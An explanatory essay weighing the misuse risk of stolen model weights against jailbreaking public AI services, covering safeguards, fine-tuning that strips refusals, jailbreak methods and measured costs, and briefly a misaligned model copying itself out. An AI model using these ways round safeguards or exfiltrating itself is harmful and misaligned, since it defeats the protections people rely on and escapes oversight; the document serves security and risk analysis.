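# Do Stolen Model Weights Add Much Risk Beyond a Determined Jailbreaker?

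## What does an attacker get from stolen weights, and what from a jailbreak?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They set the strength of the connections in a large network of simple calculations, and the developer adjusts them repeatedly as the network processes an enormous amount of text and other data. After training, the weights stay fixed and hold nearly everything the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That spending produces a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

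Most users never have access to the weights. They type into an application or write software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program communicate with another. In both cases, the model runs on the provider's servers and the user receives only its answers. "API access" here means both kinds of use. The provider can filter, log or limit requests, or cut the user off, because every request passes through its servers.

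Developers have always had commercial reasons to guard weights. A newer reason is that a thief could remove a model's protections and use it to help carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Skeptics reply that a patient attacker can already get much the same help by jailbreaking the public service. How much the two differ depends on the safeguards each attacker has to get past.

### The safeguards around a public model

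Safeguards are everything that stops a model from helping with harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, divides them into model-level and system-level measures in the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). An attacker who steals the weights gets a model with only the model-level measures in place.

The main model-level safeguard is trained refusal. People rate a model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answers they rated well, including refusals to help build a bomb. Developers then write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Some also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress what the model has already learned. Bengio and colleagues describe all these measures as "baked into the model parameters".

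System-level safeguards run on the provider's servers, around the model. The most important is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a recent version from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that combines external classifiers with probes, which are detectors that use the model's internal calculations and need little computing power. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so an ordinary user would seldom notice it.

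Monitoring is the next layer of defense after the classifiers. A provider can log what each customer asks and look for patterns across many conversations that checks on single messages would miss. It can also verify customers' identities and ban accounts it catches misusing the model. Other developers layer their defenses similarly. OpenAI released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time classifiers, enforcement against accounts and safety identifiers for API traffic, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

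Anthropic's current product line shows how much of this protection lies outside the weights. The company sells its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "the same underlying model". Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos goes to organizations that apply through a verification program for cybersecurity or the life sciences. When the first pair came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some queries to Fable, and that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A thief who copied the weights would have the model behind both products without the safeguards that make Fable suitable for general release.

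| Safeguard | Where it sits | Thief with a copy | Jailbreaker with an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, unlearning | In the weights | Lacks the knowledge, but can try to restore it by retraining | Lacks the knowledge |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Has to remove them once | Has to get past them on each request |
| Classifiers | Provider's servers | Gone | Has to get past them on each request |
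| Monitoring | Provider's servers | Gone | Has to escape notice for as long as the work lasts |
| Identity checks and account bans | Provider's servers | Gone | Has to pass the checks, and start again after a ban |

### The attacker with a copy

A thief who has copied a model's weights needs only two more things to use the model without restriction or monitoring, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organization. One is computing power, which RAND put at a cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for the models of that time. The other is the architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and thought a thief might infer it from the structure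 of the weights.

In an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, one participant guessed that a thief with only a list of named arrays of numbers might need anything from many person-months to millions of person-years to get the model working, depending on how novel its design was. The same participant called this scenario unrealistic because anyone who reaches the weights can probably take important parts of the code too. In practice, "stealing the weights" is shorthand for stealing the weights and enough else to run them. The thief also needs suitable hardware, and a terabyte-sized model requires specialized chips and people who can operate them.

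Once the model runs on the thief's machines, every system-level safeguard is gone. The classifiers are separate programs on somebody else's servers, and the stolen copy works without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a developer publishes filters alongside an open model, users can trivially switch them off.

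The remaining safeguard, trained refusals, is a pattern in the weights that further training on chosen examples, known as fine-tuning, can change. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at best make this difficult. They also report that people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of openly available text models specifically to disable safeguards. This evidence comes from models whose developers released the weights, but it should also apply to stolen weights, because fine-tuning works the same way however the holder got them. Larger models do take more computing power to retrain.

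The result is an unrestricted model, with its refusals removed and no outside safeguards. Developers build such versions for testing and call them "helpful-only". The thief has to remove the refusals only once, and afterwards asking a harmful question takes no more effort than asking a harmless one.

Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge it never had. If the developer thoroughly filtered a subject out of the training data, a model that no longer refuses may still give a poor answer. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, and other work in which it had little effect.

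### The attacker with an account

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Attackers have written requests in cipher, translated them into languages that are rare in the training data, and split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues note that many current models resist most of the older tricks, but that people keep finding new ones.

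A determined jailbreaker is an attacker with time, money and skill who has API access but no copy of the weights. Opening an account may be easy or may require an identity check. Classifiers then screen the attacker's prompts. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's classifiers flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. A flagged prompt is refused or answered by the weaker model. An unflagged prompt reaches the strong model, which may still refuse. If it complies, a classifier may block the answer before the attacker sees it. Even if the answer gets through, the provider may keep a log of the exchange and ban the attacker after a later review.

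All of this applies again to the next request. Suppose a project needs 20 useful answers and one attempt in ten succeeds. The attacker will send about 200 requests, leaving evidence of about 180 failures in the provider's records. A universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, would drastically reduce the number of requests needed, which is why developers test so hard for them. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifier system, nobody obtained answers to all eight test questions in the detail that an undefended model would give.

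Jailbreaking a model through its API has some advantages over stealing it. The jailbreaker needs no chips or engineers, pays only for what they use, and gets each new model on the day it comes out. But they can only attack a model offered through a public service, while a thief inside the company's network might be able to copy one that the developer has finished but not yet released.

### Who the two attackers are

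Most people can try to jailbreak a model but could not steal its weights, though discussions of misuse sometimes treat both as options open to the same person. Jailbreaking involves signing up for a chatbot and trying prompts, which takes persistence and perhaps some talent. Stealing the weights involves taking terabytes of closely guarded files out of a frontier laboratory, which takes a capable hacking operation or an insider.

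The RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It sorts attackers into five classes. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, these range from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to the best-resourced state operations. Eight of the 38 methods looked feasible only for attackers in the top two classes.

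That leaves 30 methods that less capable attackers could carry out at least occasionally. This count may make theft look easier than it is, because RAND scored each method against an average technology company with ordinary security, and counted it a success if it moved the attacker one step closer to the weights. A real theft would usually require several such steps in a row against a better defended target. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic methods but agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. An insider without a state's resources may already have access that a state would spend years trying to get.

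Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The scarcity of public cases proves little, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

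How much stolen weights add therefore depends on the attacker. A state able to steal weights could also jailbreak the model, and may employ weapons scientists and hackers who need less help from it. A lone extremist can try jailbreaks but could hardly steal the weights, and would benefit from them only if the thief passed on a copy or let others use the stolen model.

### Why anyone would steal weights

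Misuse is one of several motives for stealing weights. Dave Banerjee, who writes on AI security, lists the possibilities in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written. Two of the items on his list are reasons not to steal them. A thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights also reveal little about how the developer built the model, beyond its architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) supports this second point. It describes such know-how as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and generally not available as a single file that someone could copy.

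Banerjee takes some motives more seriously. An attacker might sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, although he doubts they are worth that much when open models are close behind. A country that is behind in AI might steal an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Activists might publish a stolen model out of principle, though he thinks this very unlikely. A misaligned model might copy itself out. An attacker might also remove the guardrails to produce a helpful-only model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development.

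Jailbreaking is a direct alternative to stealing weights only for attackers with this last motive, and the skeptical argument applies only to them. Even if jailbreaks gave a would-be terrorist everything that stolen weights could, a government would still have reason to steal a rival's unreleased research model, and the developer would still have reason to protect it.

### Theft and open release

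A rival can also take a model's abilities outside its developer's control without stealing the weights. In distillation, the rival collects the model's answers in bulk through the public service and trains its own model to imitate them. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

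Deliberate open release is much closer to theft in its effects. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it cannot recall them, monitor how people use them or force anyone to install a fix. For a misuser, a downloaded copy works the same way as a stolen one.

A stolen model differs from an openly released one in who has a copy and who knows about it. After an open release, everyone has access to the model, including researchers who probe it for dangers and officials who plan for its misuse. The developer also chose when to release it, and could first filter the training data or test what a hostile user might do with the model. After a theft, a single person or group may hold the copy, and possibly nobody else knows it exists. The developer probably never intended the stolen model to be used without classifiers, and may have judged it safe to offer to the public only because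 of them.

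## How does the argument that weights add little go?

Skeptics usually grant that a thief ends up with an unrestricted model. What they dispute is how much better off the thief is than someone with an ordinary account and a lot of patience. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. A determined attacker can jailbreak the public version of the model.
2. The jailbroken model is nearly as able as the unrestricted one.
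3. Whether harm follows depends on the model's own limits and on real-world obstacles, which are the same for both attackers.
4. Therefore stolen weights add little to the risk of misuse.

If premises 1 and 2 both hold, a jailbreak is a close substitute for theft. Premise 3 could support the conclusion without them, because a person who cannot grow a pathogen or get hold of the materials will fail with either a jailbroken model or a stolen one. Skeptics often move between these two arguments, though the evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

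### Where the argument comes from

The question came up in 2023, after *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that someone with the weights could remove a model's refusals using one graphics processor and less than $200. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The altered model refused under 1% of harmful prompts and did about as well as before on general tests.

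When the researchers described this on an online forum, a reader asked what it gave an attacker that the public chatbot did not. The reader listed three ways around safety training: retraining the weights, adding a jailbreak prompt, or disguising the request's purpose with a plausible pretext. The reader asked whether retraining was much more useful than a good pretext. Someone writing ransomware could present the request as ordinary programming, so a retrained model might save them only the small effort of inventing a cover story.

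The reply was that jailbreaks worked unreliably and could change the meaning of the question, and that nobody had shown a pretext that would get help with anthrax. Pretexts that worked in 2023 might also fail on later models. The reader agreed about anthrax, which is hard to ask about without mentioning it. Pretexts work best where harmful and harmless requests look alike, as they often do in computer security, so premise 1 may hold only in some fields.

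This reader reported often hearing the objection that bad actors would simply trick the public model, but did not share it, and expected retraining's advantage over pretexts to grow as models improved. Another participant gave a crude version of premise 3, that models could only reveal what a web search would find. That was a more reasonable description of the models of 2023 than of today's.

A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) published a more careful framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It assesses marginal risk, which is how much openly released models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The first three of its six steps are to name the threat and who is behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, and describe the defenses already in place. The analyst then looks for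 evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defenses could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the result with people who had no technical skill. So the added risk depends on the type of misuse as well as the model.

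The framework also applies to stolen weights. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an analyst who compares open release with API access has to examine how well the API's safeguards work. Access to the weights adds little risk if those safeguards are weak, but the marginal risk of stolen weights rises when the provider strengthens them, even though the weights haven't changed. An argument that relies on easy jailbreaks can therefore become outdated after a single product release.

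The same paper contains an early version of premise 3. It cites two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. It adds that information might not be the main barrier, and that the better places to intervene might come later in the process.

### The exchange over jailbreak resistance

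In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (December 2023), Aidan O'Gara argued that researchers should make models more resistant to deliberate attack because misuse could be catastrophic. The main reply in the comments was that a provider could manage even if people can still jailbreak its models. A would-be bioterrorist probably needs at least hundreds of answers, and the provider has to catch only one of the requests to ban the user or call the police. If monitoring independently flags just 5% of harmful requests, a plot that takes 100 requests has a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once. The chance is only 23% for a plot that takes five requests, so the argument depends heavily on how much help the attacker needs.

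The reply's writer also doubted that a competent AI assistant would make mass-casualty bioterrorism much more likely, partly because the physical work takes repeated trial and error. Another participant said that such points amounted to a general argument that catastrophes are hard to cause by any route, which is close to premise 3.

Someone then pointed out that the discussion had left out stolen weights. The writer of the reply, though fairly relaxed about misuse through an API, agreed and said that preventing theft seemed very useful. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a later version of the reply from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, warned that its proposals "don't help at all" with catastrophic misuse of open models. They would not help with a stolen copy either. Redwood Research did allow for open release if defenses against bioweapons became strong enough,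 or if other steps in making such a weapon were difficult enough. It thus treated Premise 3 as a condition that somebody would have to check.

### Recent versions

The substitution argument now appears in developers' own guidance. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes its models' weights and so has an interest in the answer. But they also note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model with such alternatives, and that a comparison made on release day cannot settle how much harm later modified versions might do.

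Scott Alexander gave a recent version of the argument from obstacles in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He observes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, since the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI, he argues, will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments to react forcefully at that point. He says the strongest counterargument is that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may try anything between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking would in any case cause alarm first.

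Alexander was writing about openly released models, and his argument depends on society noticing a small disaster in time to prevent a large one. It is less reassuring about stolen weights, because a ban on publishing weights wouldn't affect a copy that someone already holds in secret.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tends toward the opposite view. It treats highly motivated attackers as a concern even if most users would never bother to remove a model's safeguards. It also notes that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A stolen copy could serve the same purpose, so a thief might also get better at jailbreaking.

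### Putting numbers on the argument

All of this turns on words such as "nearly" and "little". A simple formula makes it easier to see how large each difference has to be:

**Expected successes = n × q × c × b**

Here n is the number of attempts an attacker can make before somebody stops them, q is the chance that the model helps at every step where an attempt needs it, and c is the share of the unrestricted model's ability that the attacker gets. Finally, b is the chance that the real-world steps then succeed, given the best help the unrestricted model could offer, so b accounts for the model's own limits. Premise 1 concerns n and q, premise 2 concerns c, and premise 3 concerns b.

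The closest published calculation is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which calculates expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. When an attack has several steps that must all succeed, the paper multiplies their chances. It then scales the harm from AI by a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for access through a public API and can be above 1 for open weights. The authors describe their values as illustrative. A single multiplier like this is hard to argue about, and n, q and c split it into parts that people can test separately.

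The numbers in the following table are invented too. They describe two attackers, first with one attempt each and then with different numbers of attempts.

| Case (invented numbers) | n | q | c | b | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, one attempt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| Stolen weights, one attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jailbreak, banned after 3 attempts | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0135 |
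| Stolen weights, 30 attempts | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

With one attempt each, the thief does about 2.2 times as well as the jailbreaker. The difference is 0.0055, or one extra success for every 180 or so attackers, which a skeptic could reasonably call little. If the jailbreaker gets 3 attempts and the thief gets 30, the thief does about 22 times as well, and the difference grows to 0.2865, or roughly two extra successes for every seven attackers. The model is equally capable in both cases, and nearly all of the change happens because nobody can ban the thief.

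The thief's advantage of 22 is the product of three ratios: 10 for attempts, 2 for the model's willingness to help and 1.1 for its ability. Real-world obstacles cancel out of this ratio because b is the same for both attackers. If b were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the thief would expect 0.003 successes and the jailbreaker 0.000135. The thief would still expect 22 times as many successes, but the absolute difference would shrink to less than 0.003.

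So the conclusion follows if either all three ratios are close to one or b is close to zero. Showing that two of the ratios are close to one isn't enough, because a large third ratio would still make the product large.

Some published estimates of AI risk compare outcomes with and without AI as a ratio and others as a difference, which can make the same finding look alarming or trivial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. A ratio shows how many times more likely an attacker is to succeed, but a developer deciding what to spend on security also needs the difference in the chance of success, multiplied by the number of attackers and the harm each success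 would do.

That last factor matters most for rare disasters. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The small difference in the one-attempt case, 0.0055 successes, then comes to 550 expected deaths per attacker. So b is "close to zero" in a useful sense only if it is small compared with the harm a success would cause.

Relying on b also weakens the case for API safeguards. If real-world obstacles stop nearly everyone, they stop nearly all jailbreakers too, so the classifiers on the public service prevent almost nothing. A skeptic can accept this, but can't easily hold both that API safeguards are vital and that theft hardly matters because of these obstacles.

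Premise 1 looks weaker when it is put into the formula. "Can jailbreak the model" may mean only that an attacker got one forbidden answer once, while q is the chance of getting every answer that a project needs. If a project needs 20 answers and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one, q is only 12%. For q to reach 50%, the chance of getting each answer would have to be nearly 97%. Retrying after a failure raises q, but each failure risks a ban and so lowers n, unless the attacker has a universal jailbreak.

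### Measuring the terms

Developers could measure some of these quantities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of risk. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes, adding the time it would take to replace any banned accounts. It also grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unrestricted model's. This grade is a reasonable proxy for c.

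The next question is who would put in that much time. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, and combine estimates of how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent and how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by making the same help take longer to get. Unlike n × q × c × b, this approach accounts for the many people who would give up long before a provider banned them.

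Their procedure estimates the risk in three situations: without the AI system, with an unrestricted version, and with the safeguarded version. They subtract the first from the third to find the risk the public service adds. The gap between the second and the third is what a novice would gain from an unrestricted copy of the weights, at least before any further retraining. A developer that followed this method would therefore have most of what it needs to test the skeptical argument on its own model.

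The formula is crude in other ways. It counts expected successes, which suits a criminal who attacks repeatedly. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once, a better measure is the chance of at least one success, which is 26% for the thief with 30 attempts if the attempts are independent. Treating c as a simple share is also questionable, because a model that lost 10% of its ability might do just as well on an easy task but fail at a hard one. Both c and b could also be higher for the thief than the formula allows, if retraining made the model better at the harmful task or at guiding someone through the physical work.

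### Choosing the baseline

An attacker without the stolen weights would use whatever else works best, which may be a model anyone can download rather than a jailbroken one. A downloadable model is as easy to misuse as a stolen one, but it may be less capable. Alexander estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose that a downloadable model has 60% of the stolen model's ability at some harmful task, and that its user gets 30 attempts, as the thief does. With b at 0.01 as before, the user can expect 0.18 successes. That is far more than the jailbreaker's 0.0135, so the thief's 0.3 should be compared with 0.18 instead. The stolen weights now add 0.12 successes, and the thief's advantage falls from 22 times to less than twice. If the open model had only 2% of the ability, perhaps because it failed at one essential step, its user could expect 0.006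 successes, and the jailbreak would again be the best alternative.

The right baseline differs between attackers and changes over time, which can hide a rise in total risk. In the example, the arrival of a good downloadable model more than halved the risk that theft added, but the attacker without stolen weights became 13 times as dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes AI developers for using inconsistent baselines and warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs unnoticed because each step looks small next to the last. Tse and colleagues likewise caution that small increases can compound over successive releases. A low marginal risk may mean that stolen weights are fairly harmless, or that equally dangerous help is already available to anyone who wants it.

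## Can a determined attacker still jailbreak the best-defended models?

Premise 1 is that a determined attacker can jailbreak the public version of a model. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support this far better for some attackers and models than for others. The results can also seem to contradict each other, partly because testers use "jailbreak" for very different achievements.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

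Jailbreaks range from getting a chatbot to insult someone to getting it to help with every stage of a cyberattack. Anthropic observes that some unlock only minor bad behavior, while others unlock a wide range of harmful answers. Many of the screenshots people post online show the minor kind, which adds almost nothing to the risk of a catastrophe.

A narrow jailbreak gets real help from a model, but only with one task or a few similar ones. Still, an alleged narrow jailbreak in cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

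A universal jailbreak is reusable. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project takes. Universal jailbreaks matter most for premise 1 because an attacker usually needs many answers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects an attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons to need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way, so it is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of defense.

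Testers disagree on how reliable a jailbreak has to be to count as universal. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The people who spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers had to get full answers to all eight test questions. A jailbreak that worked 75% of the time on each question independently would pass all eight only about 10% of the time, so it could come close to or meet FAR.AI's standard and still fail the eight-question test.

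### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026 FAR.AI published prices for jailbreaking the flagship models of four developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against each model. They started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and used software to combine these at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Attacks that did well on a small sample of harmful requests were tested on larger samples, and those that still did well were tested on 72 requests in each domain where they had done well. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

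| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The table includes any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone, the cost fell to $24. Expertise helped a lot against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks worked, compared with about three in four of those the red-teamer built. Expertise did not change the count for the two stronger models.

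Timm and colleagues' $14,000 is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. It is a minimum because a search of 1,000 random attacks would find nothing about one time in 20 even if 3 in every 1,000 worked on Claude Fable 5. The real price could be much higher, or it could be lower for someone with a better method. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed prompts and left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against the most robust models.

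FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The prices assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI also ran several hundred thousand prompts in all, and an outsider running a similar search would have to keep their accounts from being shut down. Even so, some of the attackers developers worry about could afford $14,000. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues considered novices with budgets of up to $30,000.

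The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, which suggests that even the weakest of the four models had improved in the domain that causes the most concern. But the automated graders missed about a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people had labeled. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that an attack could still pass, but the leaderboard may undercount biology jailbreaks for any of the models.

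The graders also checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. So the leaderboard measures how easily a model complies, not how good its help would be.

### What experts achieve

AISI's red team is a better test of a determined attacker. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though finding them was getting harder in some cases. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. The report came out in December 2025, and the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a rise from minutes to several hours.

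Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. He also explains that the first model was jailbroken with a public attack his team already knew. The 40-fold figure therefore compares the time to try a known attack with the time to find a new one, so it isn't a good reason to expect another 40-fold rise with each new generation of models.

Davies's team took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests, because the model's developer had focused its effort on biology. Some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others' took about five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to developers' work on safeguards. More capable models resisted attack somewhat better in a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, but the effect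 was small compared with the gains from dedicated safeguards.

Results from 2026 show no clear further rise in the time experts need to jailbreak these models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of, and AISI expected further work to find similar ones. AISI also introduced an automated attack in February that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

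In their leaderboard tests, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they tested the released models, after OpenAI had fixed the attacks it knew about. They also used fixed prompts in a chat, while the institute's experts could adapt their attacks and test long tasks in which the model uses software tools. Together, the results suggest that the safeguards on the best-defended models stop a low-effort search through common techniques, but that a skilled team can still get past them within a working day.

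That team has advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. To help the institute test its biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes of them, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that the team could probe the others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. The testers also don't have to hide. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to one chatbot before the chatbot explained how to make a lethal mixture at home. A provider might well notice a customer who did that.

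OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra seems harder to break. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and added mitigations. It doesn't expect to eliminate such attacks. It thinks any model of this type probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

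Developers can now search for jailbreaks on a scale that few attackers could match. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. An attacker who relies on automated search will probably rediscover many attacks that OpenAI has already blocked, so an unusual idea may work better.

Some of the improvement is in the model itself. OpenAI also tested its models on a fixed set of attack prompts without the classifiers and other protections on its servers. GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. But Sol's low score suggests that its good result on the leaderboard depended heavily on protections outside the weights, which a thief would not get.

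### The odds on a single attempt

Time and money measure the search for a reusable jailbreak. Another approach is to count how often individual attempts succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, using attacks of one or several messages. Its figures for November 2026 include the following models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
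|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 of them to have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, and about 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. A persistent person could make that many attempts in an afternoon. So almost anyone with a supply of good attacks can jailbreak almost any model in the weakest sense.

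The 20-answer project imagined earlier would take about 690 attempts on average at a 2.9% success rate per attempt, and about 320 at 6.2%. An attacker who notices what works and repeats it could need far fewer.

Models also varied widely in a public competition that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, where the chance of success per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a 50% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and six against Nemotron.

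### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak's price and success rate don't measure how much damage it could do. Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale on June 30, 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (CVSS is the standard scoring system for software flaws.) Anthropic then published a draft for cybersecurity that it had worked on with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system in November, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

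Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to the tools attackers already have | Produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes much effort and skill with AI models to turn into an attack | The model does most of the work |
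| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

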